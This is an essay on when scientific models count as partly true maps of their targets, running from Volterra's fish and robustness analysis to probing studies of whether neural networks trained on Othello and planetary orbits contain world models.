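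They also applied Granger causality to the average activity of several regions of the chip. In this method, one signal counts as a cause of another if its past values improve predictions of the other's future values. The method correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, where the processor keeps the results of its arithmetic. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and for Donkey Kong it suggested communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

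The researchers did not understand the processor even though they could simulate it perfectly. Their simulation was a very good map, with a variable for every transistor and an arrow for every connection, but they lacked a second map with far fewer variables, such as "the number in register A". A perfect wiring diagram does not show which groups of transistors to treat as one variable. This is why Jonas and Kording say that better theories would have been the most obvious help. Someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one, and could then have tested fairly easily whether a given group of transistors was adding. Jonas and Kording also suggest making the processor repeat a single operation while disabling its parts, so that a failure would reveal something about that operation instead of about a whole game.

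How much this study shows about neuroscience depends on how similar a chip is to a brain. Jonas and Kording list many differences. Neurons are partly random, come in hundreds of types and typically have far more inputs than a transistor. Brains can recover from damage when one region takes over the work of another. They also evolved, whereas a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Jonas and Kording argue that many of these differences should make the chip easier to understand, so if the methods fail on the chip, we should not expect them to work on a brain.

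This argument is weaker where the brain is easier to study than the processor. Jonas and Kording concede that the parts of a large mammal's brain are much more specialised than the processor's, which would make the effects of damage more informative. But they add that this specialisation may be partly an illusion, since neurons within a single area often respond in very different ways. Doctors have learned a good deal from brain injuries. In the 1860s Paul Broca linked the loss of speech to damage in part of the left frontal lobe, and later cases have broadly supported him. Jonas and Kording would reply that knowing where a function is located is only a first step towards knowing how it works.

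Jonas and Kording do not stress a further difference between the 6502 and a brain. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine, and everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the program it reads from memory. The same transistors would run any other program, so nobody should expect to find a Donkey Kong transistor. A brain has no separate program of this kind, and much of what an animal has learned is stored in the connections between its neurons. Damage to a brain might therefore reveal parts that really are specific to one ability. Jonas and Kording's criticism still holds, because a neuroscientist who finds that damage to some area abolishes one ability and spares two others has the same pattern of results as they did. Other evidence is needed to show that the area is specific to that ability.

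## Taking a model as correct in part

Jonas and Kording could check their simulation against a photograph of the chip, but ecologists and economists have no such picture of the systems they study. They also usually know that some of their models' assumptions are false. A model may assume, for example, that animals multiply without limit or that shoppers know every price. Anyone who hopes to learn about real causes from such a model has to choose which parts of it to believe.

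Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, distinguishes two ways of simplifying: abstraction, which leaves things out without saying anything false, and idealisation, which treats the target as having features it clearly lacks, such as infinite population size. The two are hard to separate in mathematics. A biologist writing in words can leave out the food supply, but an equation for population growth with no limit on food describes a population with unlimited food. A model's user therefore cannot believe what the model includes and suspend judgement about everything else, because an omission may be a false assumption.

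### Volterra's fish

Fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and the share of predators among the fish rose. After the war fishing recovered and the share fell again. Volterra devised his model to explain this change, although, as Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, notes, critics have disputed the figures. The model has two equations:

- dV/dt = rV − aVP
- dP/dt = baVP − mP

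V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, both in thousands. Without predators the prey would multiply at rate r, and without prey the predators would die off at rate m. Each predator catches aV prey a year, and each prey eaten adds b new predators.

Suppose that r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.1 and m = 0.5. The populations stay constant if there are m/(ab) = 50 thousand prey and r/a = 10 thousand predators. Each predator then eats five prey a year, which produces just enough young to replace the predators that die. If the populations start anywhere else, they cycle around these values for ever, but their averages are still 50 thousand and 10 thousand. Dividing the first equation by V gives the rate of change of the logarithm of V on the left side and r − aP on the right. The logarithm returns to its starting value after each cycle, so its rate of change averages zero. Therefore r − aP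 must also average zero, and P must average r/a. Dividing the second equation by P gives the average of V in the same way.

If a poison lowers r by 0.2 and raises m by 0.2, the averages become 70 thousand prey and 8 thousand predators. Fishing that removes both species at this rate has the same effect. Predators now die faster, so each must catch seven prey a year to keep the predator population steady, and this requires more prey. The prey multiply more slowly, so they can support fewer predators. Ecologists call this shift in favour of the prey the Volterra principle.

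On a predictive reading, the user expects 70 and 8 and has no opinion about which species eats which. The evidence for this forecast would come from earlier cases in which people poisoned or fished similar populations and counted the survivors. Records of undisturbed years would not be enough, because the forecast is about an intervention.

Someone who takes the model as correct in part might not trust the figures of 70 and 8 but still believe that predators hold down the number of prey, that the supply of prey limits the predators, and that poison will therefore favour the prey. Experiments could test each link separately. Removing predators from an enclosure should let the prey increase, and adding prey should let the predators increase. This person also needs evidence that the poison has no other important effect on either species.

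A full map reading takes every term in the equations to describe the real populations. It implies that without predators, 50 thousand prey would become 7.4 million in five years. It also implies that a predator that eats five prey a year when there are 50 thousand would eat 50 a year when there are 500 thousand. To support this reading, ecologists would have to measure all four rates independently and check the form of each term at many population sizes. They would almost certainly find the reading false, because prey run out of food and predators get full.

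### From a false model to a conclusion about the world

In *Models, Fictions, and Conditionals*, Godfrey-Smith explains how a model with false assumptions can still support a conclusion about a real system. Working through a model yields a conditional, "if A, then C", in which A contains all the model's assumptions and C is the result. His route from there to the world has five steps, which for the fish are:

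1. If a sea were exactly as the equations specify, this poison would lower the ratio of predators to prey from 0.20 to 0.11.
2. If a sea were approximately like that, the poison would lower the ratio by approximately that much.
3. Either this sea is not approximately like that, or the poison will lower the ratio by approximately that much.
4. This sea is approximately like that.
5. The poison will lower the ratio by approximately that much.

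The conditionals in the first two steps describe what would happen in a certain kind of sea, whether or not such a sea exists. The third step is about the actual sea, and is false only if the sea is approximately as described and the ratio does not fall as expected. The fourth needs information from outside the model. The fifth follows from the third and fourth.

The step from 1 to 2 is not logically valid. An exactly correct credit card number will pay a bill, but an approximately correct one will not pay even part of it. Godfrey-Smith thinks the step is still often reasonable, and that knowing when to take it is an important skill. It is reasonable for a pendulum, for example. The textbook formula for the period is exact only for vanishingly small swings, but a pendulum that swings 20° to each side takes only about 0.8% longer than the formula gives. At 90° it takes 18% longer.

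One model can support the step for some results and not for others. Suppose the Adriatic has room for at most 2 million prey, which is 40 times the average number in the example. Adding this limit to the equations barely changes the effect of the poison. But instead of continuing forever, the cycles shrink by half about every 55 years until the populations settle at constant values. A user can therefore accept that the poison will favour the prey and reject the endless cycles, although both results follow from the same false assumptions.

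Even the first step is a claim about physical things, not only about mathematics. It is a mathematical truth that 7 + 5 = 12, but someone who puts seven marbles on a table and adds five may not end up with twelve, because some may roll off. Godfrey-Smith leaves open whether conditionals of this kind are strictly true. Alan Hájek has argued that most of them are false, since something unlikely might always have happened instead. On Godfrey-Smith's account, such conditionals can still be better or worse guides to what a real system will do.

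### Partial truth and matching counterfactuals

Levy, who denies that there is a separate model between the description and the target, explains the success of false descriptions differently. He draws on the philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea that a false sentence can have a true part. For example, if numbers do not exist, "the number of planets is eight" is not strictly true, but it still contains a truth about the solar system. Similarly, the description of an ideal gas contains some truths about real gases along with false simplifications. We learn from it by subtracting the false part.

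Partial truth differs from approximation because the part that is true can be exact, as the count of the planets is. In the fish example, someone who prefers partial truth would keep "predators catch more prey when prey are more numerous" and subtract "in exact proportion". Someone who prefers approximation would keep the proportion and say how far it is from the real catch over some range of prey numbers. Godfrey-Smith prefers approximation, partly because scientists do compare models with targets for similarity, but he allows that the two accounts may be equivalent. Partial truth seems better suited to describing the direction of the poison's effect, and approximation to describing its size.

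Alisa Bokulich has proposed a stricter standard for models that explain. She requires the model and its target to have the same structure of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if something had been different. Volterra's model fails this test if every counterfactual counts, because it has an absurd implication about what would happen without predators. Godfrey-Smith suggests requiring only an approximate match. A user would then have to say which counterfactuals the match covers. For example, it might cover moderate changes in the death rates of both species, but not the removal of either.

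Some parts of a model may help its user say true things even if those parts don't correspond, even approximately, to anything real. Toon, in *Fictionalism and the folk*, borrows an example from Kendall Walton. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot makes a true claim about a coastline by pretending that Italy is a boot. Toon suggests that people talk about beliefs and desires in a similar way, describing a person by pretending that certain states exist inside his or her head. This goes beyond prediction, because the speaker makes a claim about the person. But the inner states in the pretence need not correspond to anything in the brain, just as the claim about Crotone can be true although Italy is not a boot.

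### Agreement among false models

If every available model is false, one can still ask which results depend on the false assumptions. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins recommended that modellers derive the same result from several models with different simplifications. He called a result that all the models share "the intersection of independent lies". The practice is now called robustness analysis.

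Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, applies it to the Volterra principle. One alternative model multiplies the prey's growth rate by 1 − V/K, where K is the largest number of prey that the environment can support. Another also replaces each predator's catch, aV, with c(1 − e^(−aV/c)), which levels off towards a maximum of c prey a year. With the same rates as before, K = 200 thousand and c = 20, the results are:

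| Model | Prey and predators before the poison (thousands) | After the poison | Predators per 100 prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra's original | 50 and 10 | 70 and 8 | 20, falling to 11 |
| Limited room for prey | 50 and 7.5 | 70 and 5.2 | 15, falling to 7 |
| Limited room, and predators that get full | 58 and 8.2 | 86 and 5.6 | 14, falling to 7 |

The numbers differ, and the endless cycles occur only in the original model, but in all three the poison favours the prey. Weisberg next looks for the shared structure that produces this result, which here is that each population mainly controls the other. He then states that if real populations have this structure, a poison that harms both will, other things being equal, favour the prey. Finally, he asks what could prevent the structure from producing this result. In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) extended the analysis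 to simulations of individual animals and found that the principle held there too.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not evidence about the world. If we know that at least one of the models is true, a result that follows from all of them must be true. But modellers use robustness analysis when they know, or suspect, that every model is false, and false models can all imply the same false result. Suppose the poison also kills the plankton that the prey eat, so that the sea can support only 40 thousand prey. The prey will then decline from 50 thousand to 40 thousand, although all three models in the table predict an increase.

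Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that his argument was about models with a common core. Call the core C, the varying assumptions V₁, V₂ and so on, and the result R. If C leads to R when combined with each admissible alternative, then C leads to R whichever alternative is true. Nobody can try every alternative in practice, but trying a wide range of them makes it more reasonable to think that C usually leads to R. Observation guides the choice of the core and tests the predictions. Weisberg adds that biologists can treat a mathematical dependence as a causal one because they already have evidence that equations of this general kind can represent populations.

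Räz shows that the three models in the table are special cases of a single general one, so they are not fully independent, and their agreement is less surprising than it looks. But he also gives a better reason to believe the result by proving it for the general model. When the populations are constant, the number of predators per prey equals the prey's growth rate per head divided by the catch per predator. The poison lowers the prey's growth rate. It also shortens the predators' lives, so each must catch more to keep their numbers up, which requires more numerous prey. If crowding never speeds up the prey's growth and predators always catch more when prey are more numerous, the ratio of predators to prey must fall.

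The proof also shows where to look for exceptions. Räz notes that small prey populations may grow faster per head as they get larger, and the principle can then fail. He adds that in some models with easily satisfied predators, the populations never stabilize, and nobody has shown that their averages equal the constant values used in the proof.

Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* answers a 2025 paper in which Orzack, Sober and a colleague argue that a derivation is a logical truth, and that learning a logical truth cannot raise the probability of anything. Lehtinen replies that this holds only for someone who already knows everything that follows from every assumption, which real modellers do not. For example, when they derive the Volterra principle without assuming that prey have nowhere to hide, they learn that the assumption was unnecessary, and they may become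 more confident that the core is responsible for the result. He agrees that this does not by itself supply empirical evidence, but it can help existing evidence for the core to support the result.

Orzack and Sober seem right that the comparison cannot show whether a real sea has the common structure. But it does leave ecologists with less to check. They might have thought that the Volterra principle required prey with unlimited food, but after the comparison they can concentrate on whether the two species control each other and whether the poison acts in some further way. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, robustness analysis supports the step from 1 to 2, and fieldwork has to supply step 4.

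### Structure that survives a change of theory

John Worrall proposed the modern version of structural realism in 1989, as a way to accept both the no-miracles argument and Laudan's evidence against it. Worrall's main example was Fresnel's account of how light reflects. If light strikes glass at an angle i and continues inside it at an angle r, then for one direction of polarisation the reflected wave's amplitude, as a fraction of the incoming wave's, has the size

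sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

For ordinary glass and light arriving at 45°, r is about 28° and the fraction is 0.30. The energy of a wave is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so the glass reflects about 9% of the light. Fresnel derived his equations from the ether theory, but they also follow from James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, in which light consists of changing electric and magnetic fields. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about the nature of light but right about its structure.

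On this view, the correct part of Fresnel's theory is the relations that its equations express, and the ether is a useful fiction. It is hard to separate the two before a better theory arrives, and a physicist in the 1820s had no later theory to compare with Fresnel's. Worrall also recognised that equations seldom survive unchanged. More often the old equations approximate the new ones under certain conditions, as Newton's laws do at speeds well below that of light. Max Newman had objected in 1928 that we learn almost nothing about the world from a claim about structure alone.

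The next two models in the table change Volterra's equations but preserve the direction of each influence. More predators still mean slower growth for the prey, and more prey still mean faster growth for the predators. A structural realist could believe this much about the fish. But the equations alone do not identify what is influencing what, since Lotka used the same ones for chemical reactions. To apply them to the Adriatic, one must also believe that there are predators and that they eat the prey, and these beliefs go beyond structure.

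### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett proposed a different test in his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*. He held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, even if nobody has found that description. His example is a picture of ten rows of ninety dots, forming five black squares separated by white ones, in which random noise has changed some dots from black to white or the reverse. Storing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A computer could instead store the rule for the squares and a list of exceptions. If noise has changed 1% of the dots, an efficient code for the exceptions needs only about 73 bits. At 10% it needs about 420, and at 25% about 730. At 50% the squares have disappeared, so storing the rule and exceptions saves nothing.

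Dennett also used the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If it hits nothing, one can predict where it will be after 400 steps by counting 100 cells along the diagonal, instead of applying the rule to every cell 400 times. The cells themselves do not move, and gliders are not part of the rule, but Dennett saw no reason to call gliders unreal. He similarly thought beliefs could be real without being separate parts of the brain.

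For Dennett, a useful description can leave out most of the detail without being a fiction. He also accepted that two people might find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few, and that there might be no further fact about which was right. The distinction between a real pattern and a useful fiction is therefore much less sharp than Worrall's distinction between structure and ether.

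Compression alone, however, does not show that a pattern is causal. In the earlier example of 100 days with 16 storms, a list of the stormy days takes about 63 bits. Someone who already has the barometer readings needs only about 42, because the readings make the storms easier to predict. By Dennett's test the connection between readings and storms is a real pattern, but moving the needle would not cause a storm. Godfrey-Smith warns against the related mistake of treating a useful statistical summary as an additional cause. Gliders pass a stronger test, because a description in terms of gliders correctly predicts the results of at least some interventions. For example, erasing a glider before it reaches another object can prevent the collision.

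### Perspectivism and the motor cortex

Perspectivists hold that people can know the world only from particular points of view, which depend on their methods, concepts and aims. Mazviita Chirimuuta examines this idea in a chapter of *Understanding Perspectivism* (edited by Massimi and McCoy, 2020). Her example is a dispute about the motor cortex, a part of the brain that helps control movement.

Some neuroscientists think that neurons in the motor cortex represent movements. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues modelled each neuron as firing fastest when the arm moves in the neuron's preferred direction, with the rate falling as the cosine of the angle away from it. Such a neuron might fire 35 times a second in its preferred direction, 20 times at right angles to it and 5 times in the opposite direction. Researchers usually average over many repetitions of a movement and treat the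 variation between repetitions as noise.

Others describe the motor cortex as a generator of patterns. They record many neurons at once and look for a few combined quantities that capture most of the activity. About ten may be enough for 100 neurons. During a reach, the state of the whole group traces a path through a space with one dimension for each quantity, and the researchers study how this path develops and drives the muscles. Many individual neurons may have no clear relation to any feature of the movement. This approach can also explain some of the variation that the other approach treats as noise.

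Chirimuuta argues that both groups simplify a brain that is constantly changing. The simple paths in the second approach may partly reflect the simple tasks that animals perform in laboratories, so describing change does not necessarily make this approach closer to the truth. Success in applications does not show which approach is closer to the truth either. Engineers have used models of what neurons represent to build devices that let a brain control a cursor or a robot. Some of the assumptions in these models are false, and the devices work partly because the brain adapts to the devices.

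Michela Massimi has tried to show that perspectivism is compatible with realism. On her account, a claim made from one perspective must also stand up when scientists assess it from others. For example, the theory of fluids treats water as a viscous liquid. Statistical mechanics describes water as molecules that individually have no viscosity, but physicists can use the theory to derive the liquid's viscosity. Claims about the motor cortex meet this standard only in part. One perspective concludes that the motor cortex represents movements and the other that it generates patterns, though each can reproduce many of the other's numerical results. Chirimuuta sees a dilemma here. If the perspectives need to agree only about the numbers, perspectivism becomes a form of instrumentalism. If they must also agree about what the motor cortex does, one of them is presumably closer to the truth, and there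 is no reason to keep both.

Chirimuuta prefers a more modest view, on which what it takes for a claim to be true depends on the perspective from which someone makes it. The claim "these neurons represent movements" can then be true from one perspective and false from the other. Whether a model is partly correct or a useful fiction therefore also depends on the perspective, and there is no neutral position from which to decide.

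The dilemma seems less severe if we separate claims about interventions from broader claims about what the motor cortex is for. Suppose an experimenter makes one neuron fire faster during a reach. Someone who interprets the cosine rule causally might expect the arm to veer towards that neuron's preferred direction, whatever the other neurons are doing. A person who instead interprets the pattern model this way would expect the effect to depend on the state of the whole group at that moment. Both could accept the result and still disagree about whether the neurons represent anything.

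## Does a network that predicts well contain a map of what it predicts?

The scientists who modelled fish populations and the motor cortex chose their variables and explained what each one represented. Nobody does this for the inside of a neural network. Training rewards only accurate outputs, so a network's success directly shows only that its outputs are accurate. To read the network as a map, one has to find out whether anything inside it corresponds to the causes of what it predicts.

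Researchers often call such a map a "world model", but they use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers learned simulators and video generators, and that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a world model. Some of the researchers discussed below mean a record of the world's current state, such as the position on a game board. Others mean an account of how that state changes, or of what causes what.

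### Link uncertainty

Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* argues that the main obstacle to scientists learning from neural networks is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to its target, rather than the networks' complexity.

Thomas Schelling's model of segregation shows the difference between understanding a model and having evidence that it describes a real cause. Two kinds of coin sit on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, although a coin can be in the minority without moving. Anyone can understand this model, but at first it showed only how segregation could arise, whether someone ran it on a computer or a checkerboard. Later surveys of where people prefer to live provided limited evidence that such preferences are an actual cause.

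Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One of them, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of about 700,000 people. It predicted 78 conditions in 76,214 patients and raised predictive accuracy by 15%. But it did badly on diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, which can help predict a disease without causing it.

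Another network classifies photographs of moles as healthy or cancerous. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with cancer, so the network can help them explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. The third network used photographs from dating sites. Shown five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, it could tell which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and sexual orientation. But the network also used grooming and the way people pose for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with those hormones. In Sullivan's view, we can learn more from the mole network because there is better evidence connecting a mole's appearance with cancer, not because anyone understands that network's workings better.

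Sullivan suggests that not knowing a network's inner workings can be as harmless as a climate scientist not knowing which method a program uses to compute factorials. Critics object that the scientist knows what a factorial is, while nobody has a comparable description of what a network computes. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits from a grid of 28 × 28 black or white dots gives an answer for each of about 10²³⁶ possible pictures, and people have labelled only tens of thousands of them. Sullivan also mentions saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the output. But each map describes only one picture, and some methods produce similar maps even after researchers scramble the network's weights.

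Both sides seem right, but about different links. Evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer connects the network's inputs and outputs to the world, and doctors can collect it without examining the network's internal states. Reading the network as a map also requires evidence that particular internal states correspond to particular things in the world. Nobody can collect that evidence while the network remains opaque, so opacity is a source of link uncertainty for this reading.

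Philosophers also disagree about which kind of model a network resembles. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* likens networks used in science to highly idealised toy models, which can be useful without resembling their targets. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, treats networks as phenomenological models, which describe observable patterns but not what produces them.

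### The Othello network

Board games make it easier to look for a map inside a network, because researchers know the exact state of the board at every moment. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which a list of earlier moves does not include.

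In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer only on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, without showing it a board or the rules. After training, its first choice for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of test cases, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

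They then looked for the board in the network's activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to recover a fact from a network's internal state. A linear probe, which takes weighted sums of the activations, was wrong about at least 20% of squares in every layer. A slightly more complex probe was wrong about only 1.7% in the best layer. The moves determine the board, so a powerful enough probe could compute the board from information about the moves alone. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so the trained network must have done most of the computation itself.

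Successful decoding shows that the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe reported that one square had changed, for example from white to black. They had to repeat the change in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the network made an average of 0.12 errors (wrong or missing moves), compared with 2.68 when its predictions from before the change were scored against the same board. In another 1,000 cases, the altered boards were ones that no legal game can produce, and the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59.

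This is good evidence that the network contains a partial map. The decoded squares affect the network's choice of moves as real squares affect which moves are legal, even for boards unlike any in training. But this is not evidence that the network works out the board by turning over discs one move at a time, as a player would.

Later work simplified the description of the board inside the network. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that linear probes succeed if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether it is black. The current player's discs are black on black's turn and white on white's turn, and no weighted sum of ownership and turn gives a disc's colour. The first linear probes failed because they were trained to detect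 colour. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applied new probing methods to several other language models.

### The orbit experiment

A map of a game board describes a state, but a map of causes must also describe what makes the state change. Planetary motion is a useful test because people predicted it accurately before they understood its causes. Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the Sun. For a single light planet and an undisturbed sun, the two accounts predict the same positions, but they differ about interventions. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would escape along a parabola, but someone who could only extrapolate the orbit would expect the planet to keep circling.

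Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had stopped moving.

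To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it, which means that they trained it further on a small new task. The task was to give the force on each planet. In a test on our own solar system they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, and the network's answers for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula, to find the law that its answers implied. The correct law is

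F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. In five samples of solar systems the program found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance makes no difference at all. When Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that relies on the two most similar known cases, its answers led to Newton's law in all five samples.

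This comparison is not entirely fair. A light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network could not have inferred that mass from the positions, while the simple method was given it. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the network two correct forces from each test system. In the test on our solar system, they also rescaled the forces for each planet so that its mass no longer mattered. They then trained a network on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, where both masses can be inferred from the motion, and the resulting formula was still wrong. The missing masses therefore don't seem to explain the whole failure.

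A further objection is that fine-tuning tests how a network learns a new task, which may not reveal everything it already contains. The network might calculate something like a force when it predicts positions, yet learn the new task without using that calculation. Vafa and colleagues, however, chose the test to find out which functions a network tends to learn from little data, which they call its inductive bias. In their view, a network that has learned Newton's mechanics should easily learn other quantities that depend on the same masses, positions and velocities.

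### Othello again

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to Othello. They gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled lists of moves, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the network learned new tasks by using the board position, it would give the same answer to two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and often different answers to lists that lead to different positions.

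On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. A network with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the transformer's training had not helped with this task. The transformer was more likely to confuse two positions if they allowed the same next moves. This makes sense because it was rewarded only for predicting legal moves. It received the whole list of earlier moves at each turn, so it didn't need to store the complete board between turns.

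Vafa and colleagues asked a different question from Li and colleagues, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues trained probes to find the board in the network, then showed that the network used it to choose moves. Vafa and colleagues showed that the network did not readily use the board to learn an arbitrary new labelling from 100 examples. Earlier training on Othello did help with more natural tasks. For example, when transformers were trained to say which colour had more discs, one that had already learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

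One possible explanation is that the network works out the board using many narrow rules, each of which applies to a few squares or patterns of moves. In a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, jylin04 and colleagues described the Othello network as such a "bag of heuristics". A network like this could contain a nearly correct map of the squares, but the steps that produce the map would not represent the rules that change a real board.

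### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had failed and whether changing its design would help. Part of the problem was the 7,000 bins. A network that receives positions as bins learns a separate list of numbers for each bin. These lists start out random, so those for neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues examined the lists in Vafa and colleagues' trained network and looked for a direction along which they lined up with true position. The best direction gave an R² of about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. A network that cannot locate a planet accurately will have difficulty calculating a force that depends on distance.

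In smaller experiments with waves in one dimension, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of this internal ruler followed a simple formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Here V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, and making up for this takes about 2.2 times as much data.

They therefore gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This caused another problem, because small errors built up when the network used its own predictions as inputs. Adding random noise to the positions during training made it more robust. The improved network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. To get forces, they also had to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics needs only the last two positions:

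next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration

A network given a long record of positions can fit the whole curve, but little of the curve is available to a network given only the last few positions. Liu and colleagues found that the network with the short record developed an internal representation of the force.

Transformers can therefore learn something like Newton's account, and the failure of one orbit network does not show that transformers in general cannot. But the ellipse-fitting network also predicted well, so accurate prediction did not determine which account a network learned. The length of the record made the difference, and the researchers already knew that a short one suits Newton's laws. Someone studying an unknown law could train both kinds of network, but would then need other evidence to choose between them.

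### What it takes to adapt to interventions

Some theorists approach the question from the other direction and ask what a system must have learned if it can do certain things. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to achieve something. They measure its performance by its regret, δ, which is how much less value it achieves on average than the best possible agent would. Their main result requires several assumptions:

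- The agent's decision does not alter the part of the environment that determines how good the decision is. Predicting the weather is an example, since a forecast leaves the weather as it was.
- The best decision depends on how probable the different states of the environment are.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place, and its regret stays below δ after every intervention that sets or transforms a variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions.

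They prove that someone who knows only the agent's decisions in all these conditions, and how good each decision is in each state, can reconstruct a causal model of the environment. With δ = 0 the reconstruction includes every variable that affects the value of the decision, with the correct arrows and probabilities. A few finely balanced environments are exceptions. When δ is above zero, some weak arrows may be missing, and the probabilities satisfy

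|P′(v | causes of v) − P(v | causes of v)| ≤ γ(δ)

where P is the true probability, P′ is the reconstructed one, and γ(δ) is an error limit that is zero at δ = 0 and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small.

The proof depends on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that sailing is worth 1 to a captain in calm weather and −3 in a storm, and that staying in port is worth 0. The captain should sail if the chance of a storm is below 25%. An investigator tells the captain, who cannot see the sky, that someone has either fixed the barometer's needle at "low", with probability q, or caused a storm, with probability 1 − q. If storms occur on 16% of days regardless of where the needle is set, the chance of a storm is 0.16q + (1 − q), which falls to 25% at q = 0.893. An investigator who sees the captain switch to sailing at this value can calculate the 16% from it. A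 captain who thought that setting the needle to "low" produces storms 60% of the time would not sail at any value of q.

If the captain's regret may be as high as 0.04, the switch can come a little early or late, and the investigator's estimate will lie between about 15% and 17%. Doubling the regret roughly doubles the possible error. With many such mixtures, the investigator can also find out how variables the captain never sees affect one another.

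An agent unsurprisingly needs causal knowledge to cope with every intervention, but it is less obvious that a single kind of decision can reveal so much of that knowledge. The assumption that an agent can cope with every intervention is very demanding, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer to reveal less. They also point out that an agent cannot learn the causal structure if its training data fit more than one, as records of an undisturbed system often do. The orbit network was trained only on undisturbed orbits, so its accurate predictions did not meet the theorem's conditions.

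### What it takes to achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. The chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ is a fixed number P. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of success at each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ here is a failure rate.

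An investigator can then use the agent's choices to calculate an estimate P̂ of each P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an agent that rarely fails at long goals, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. The general formula gives these limits:

| True P | Length of goals, n | Failure rate, δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
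| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1,001 | 0.1 | 0.024 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

Even an agent that fails often must have learned a lot if it can handle very long goals. But in the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about rare events.

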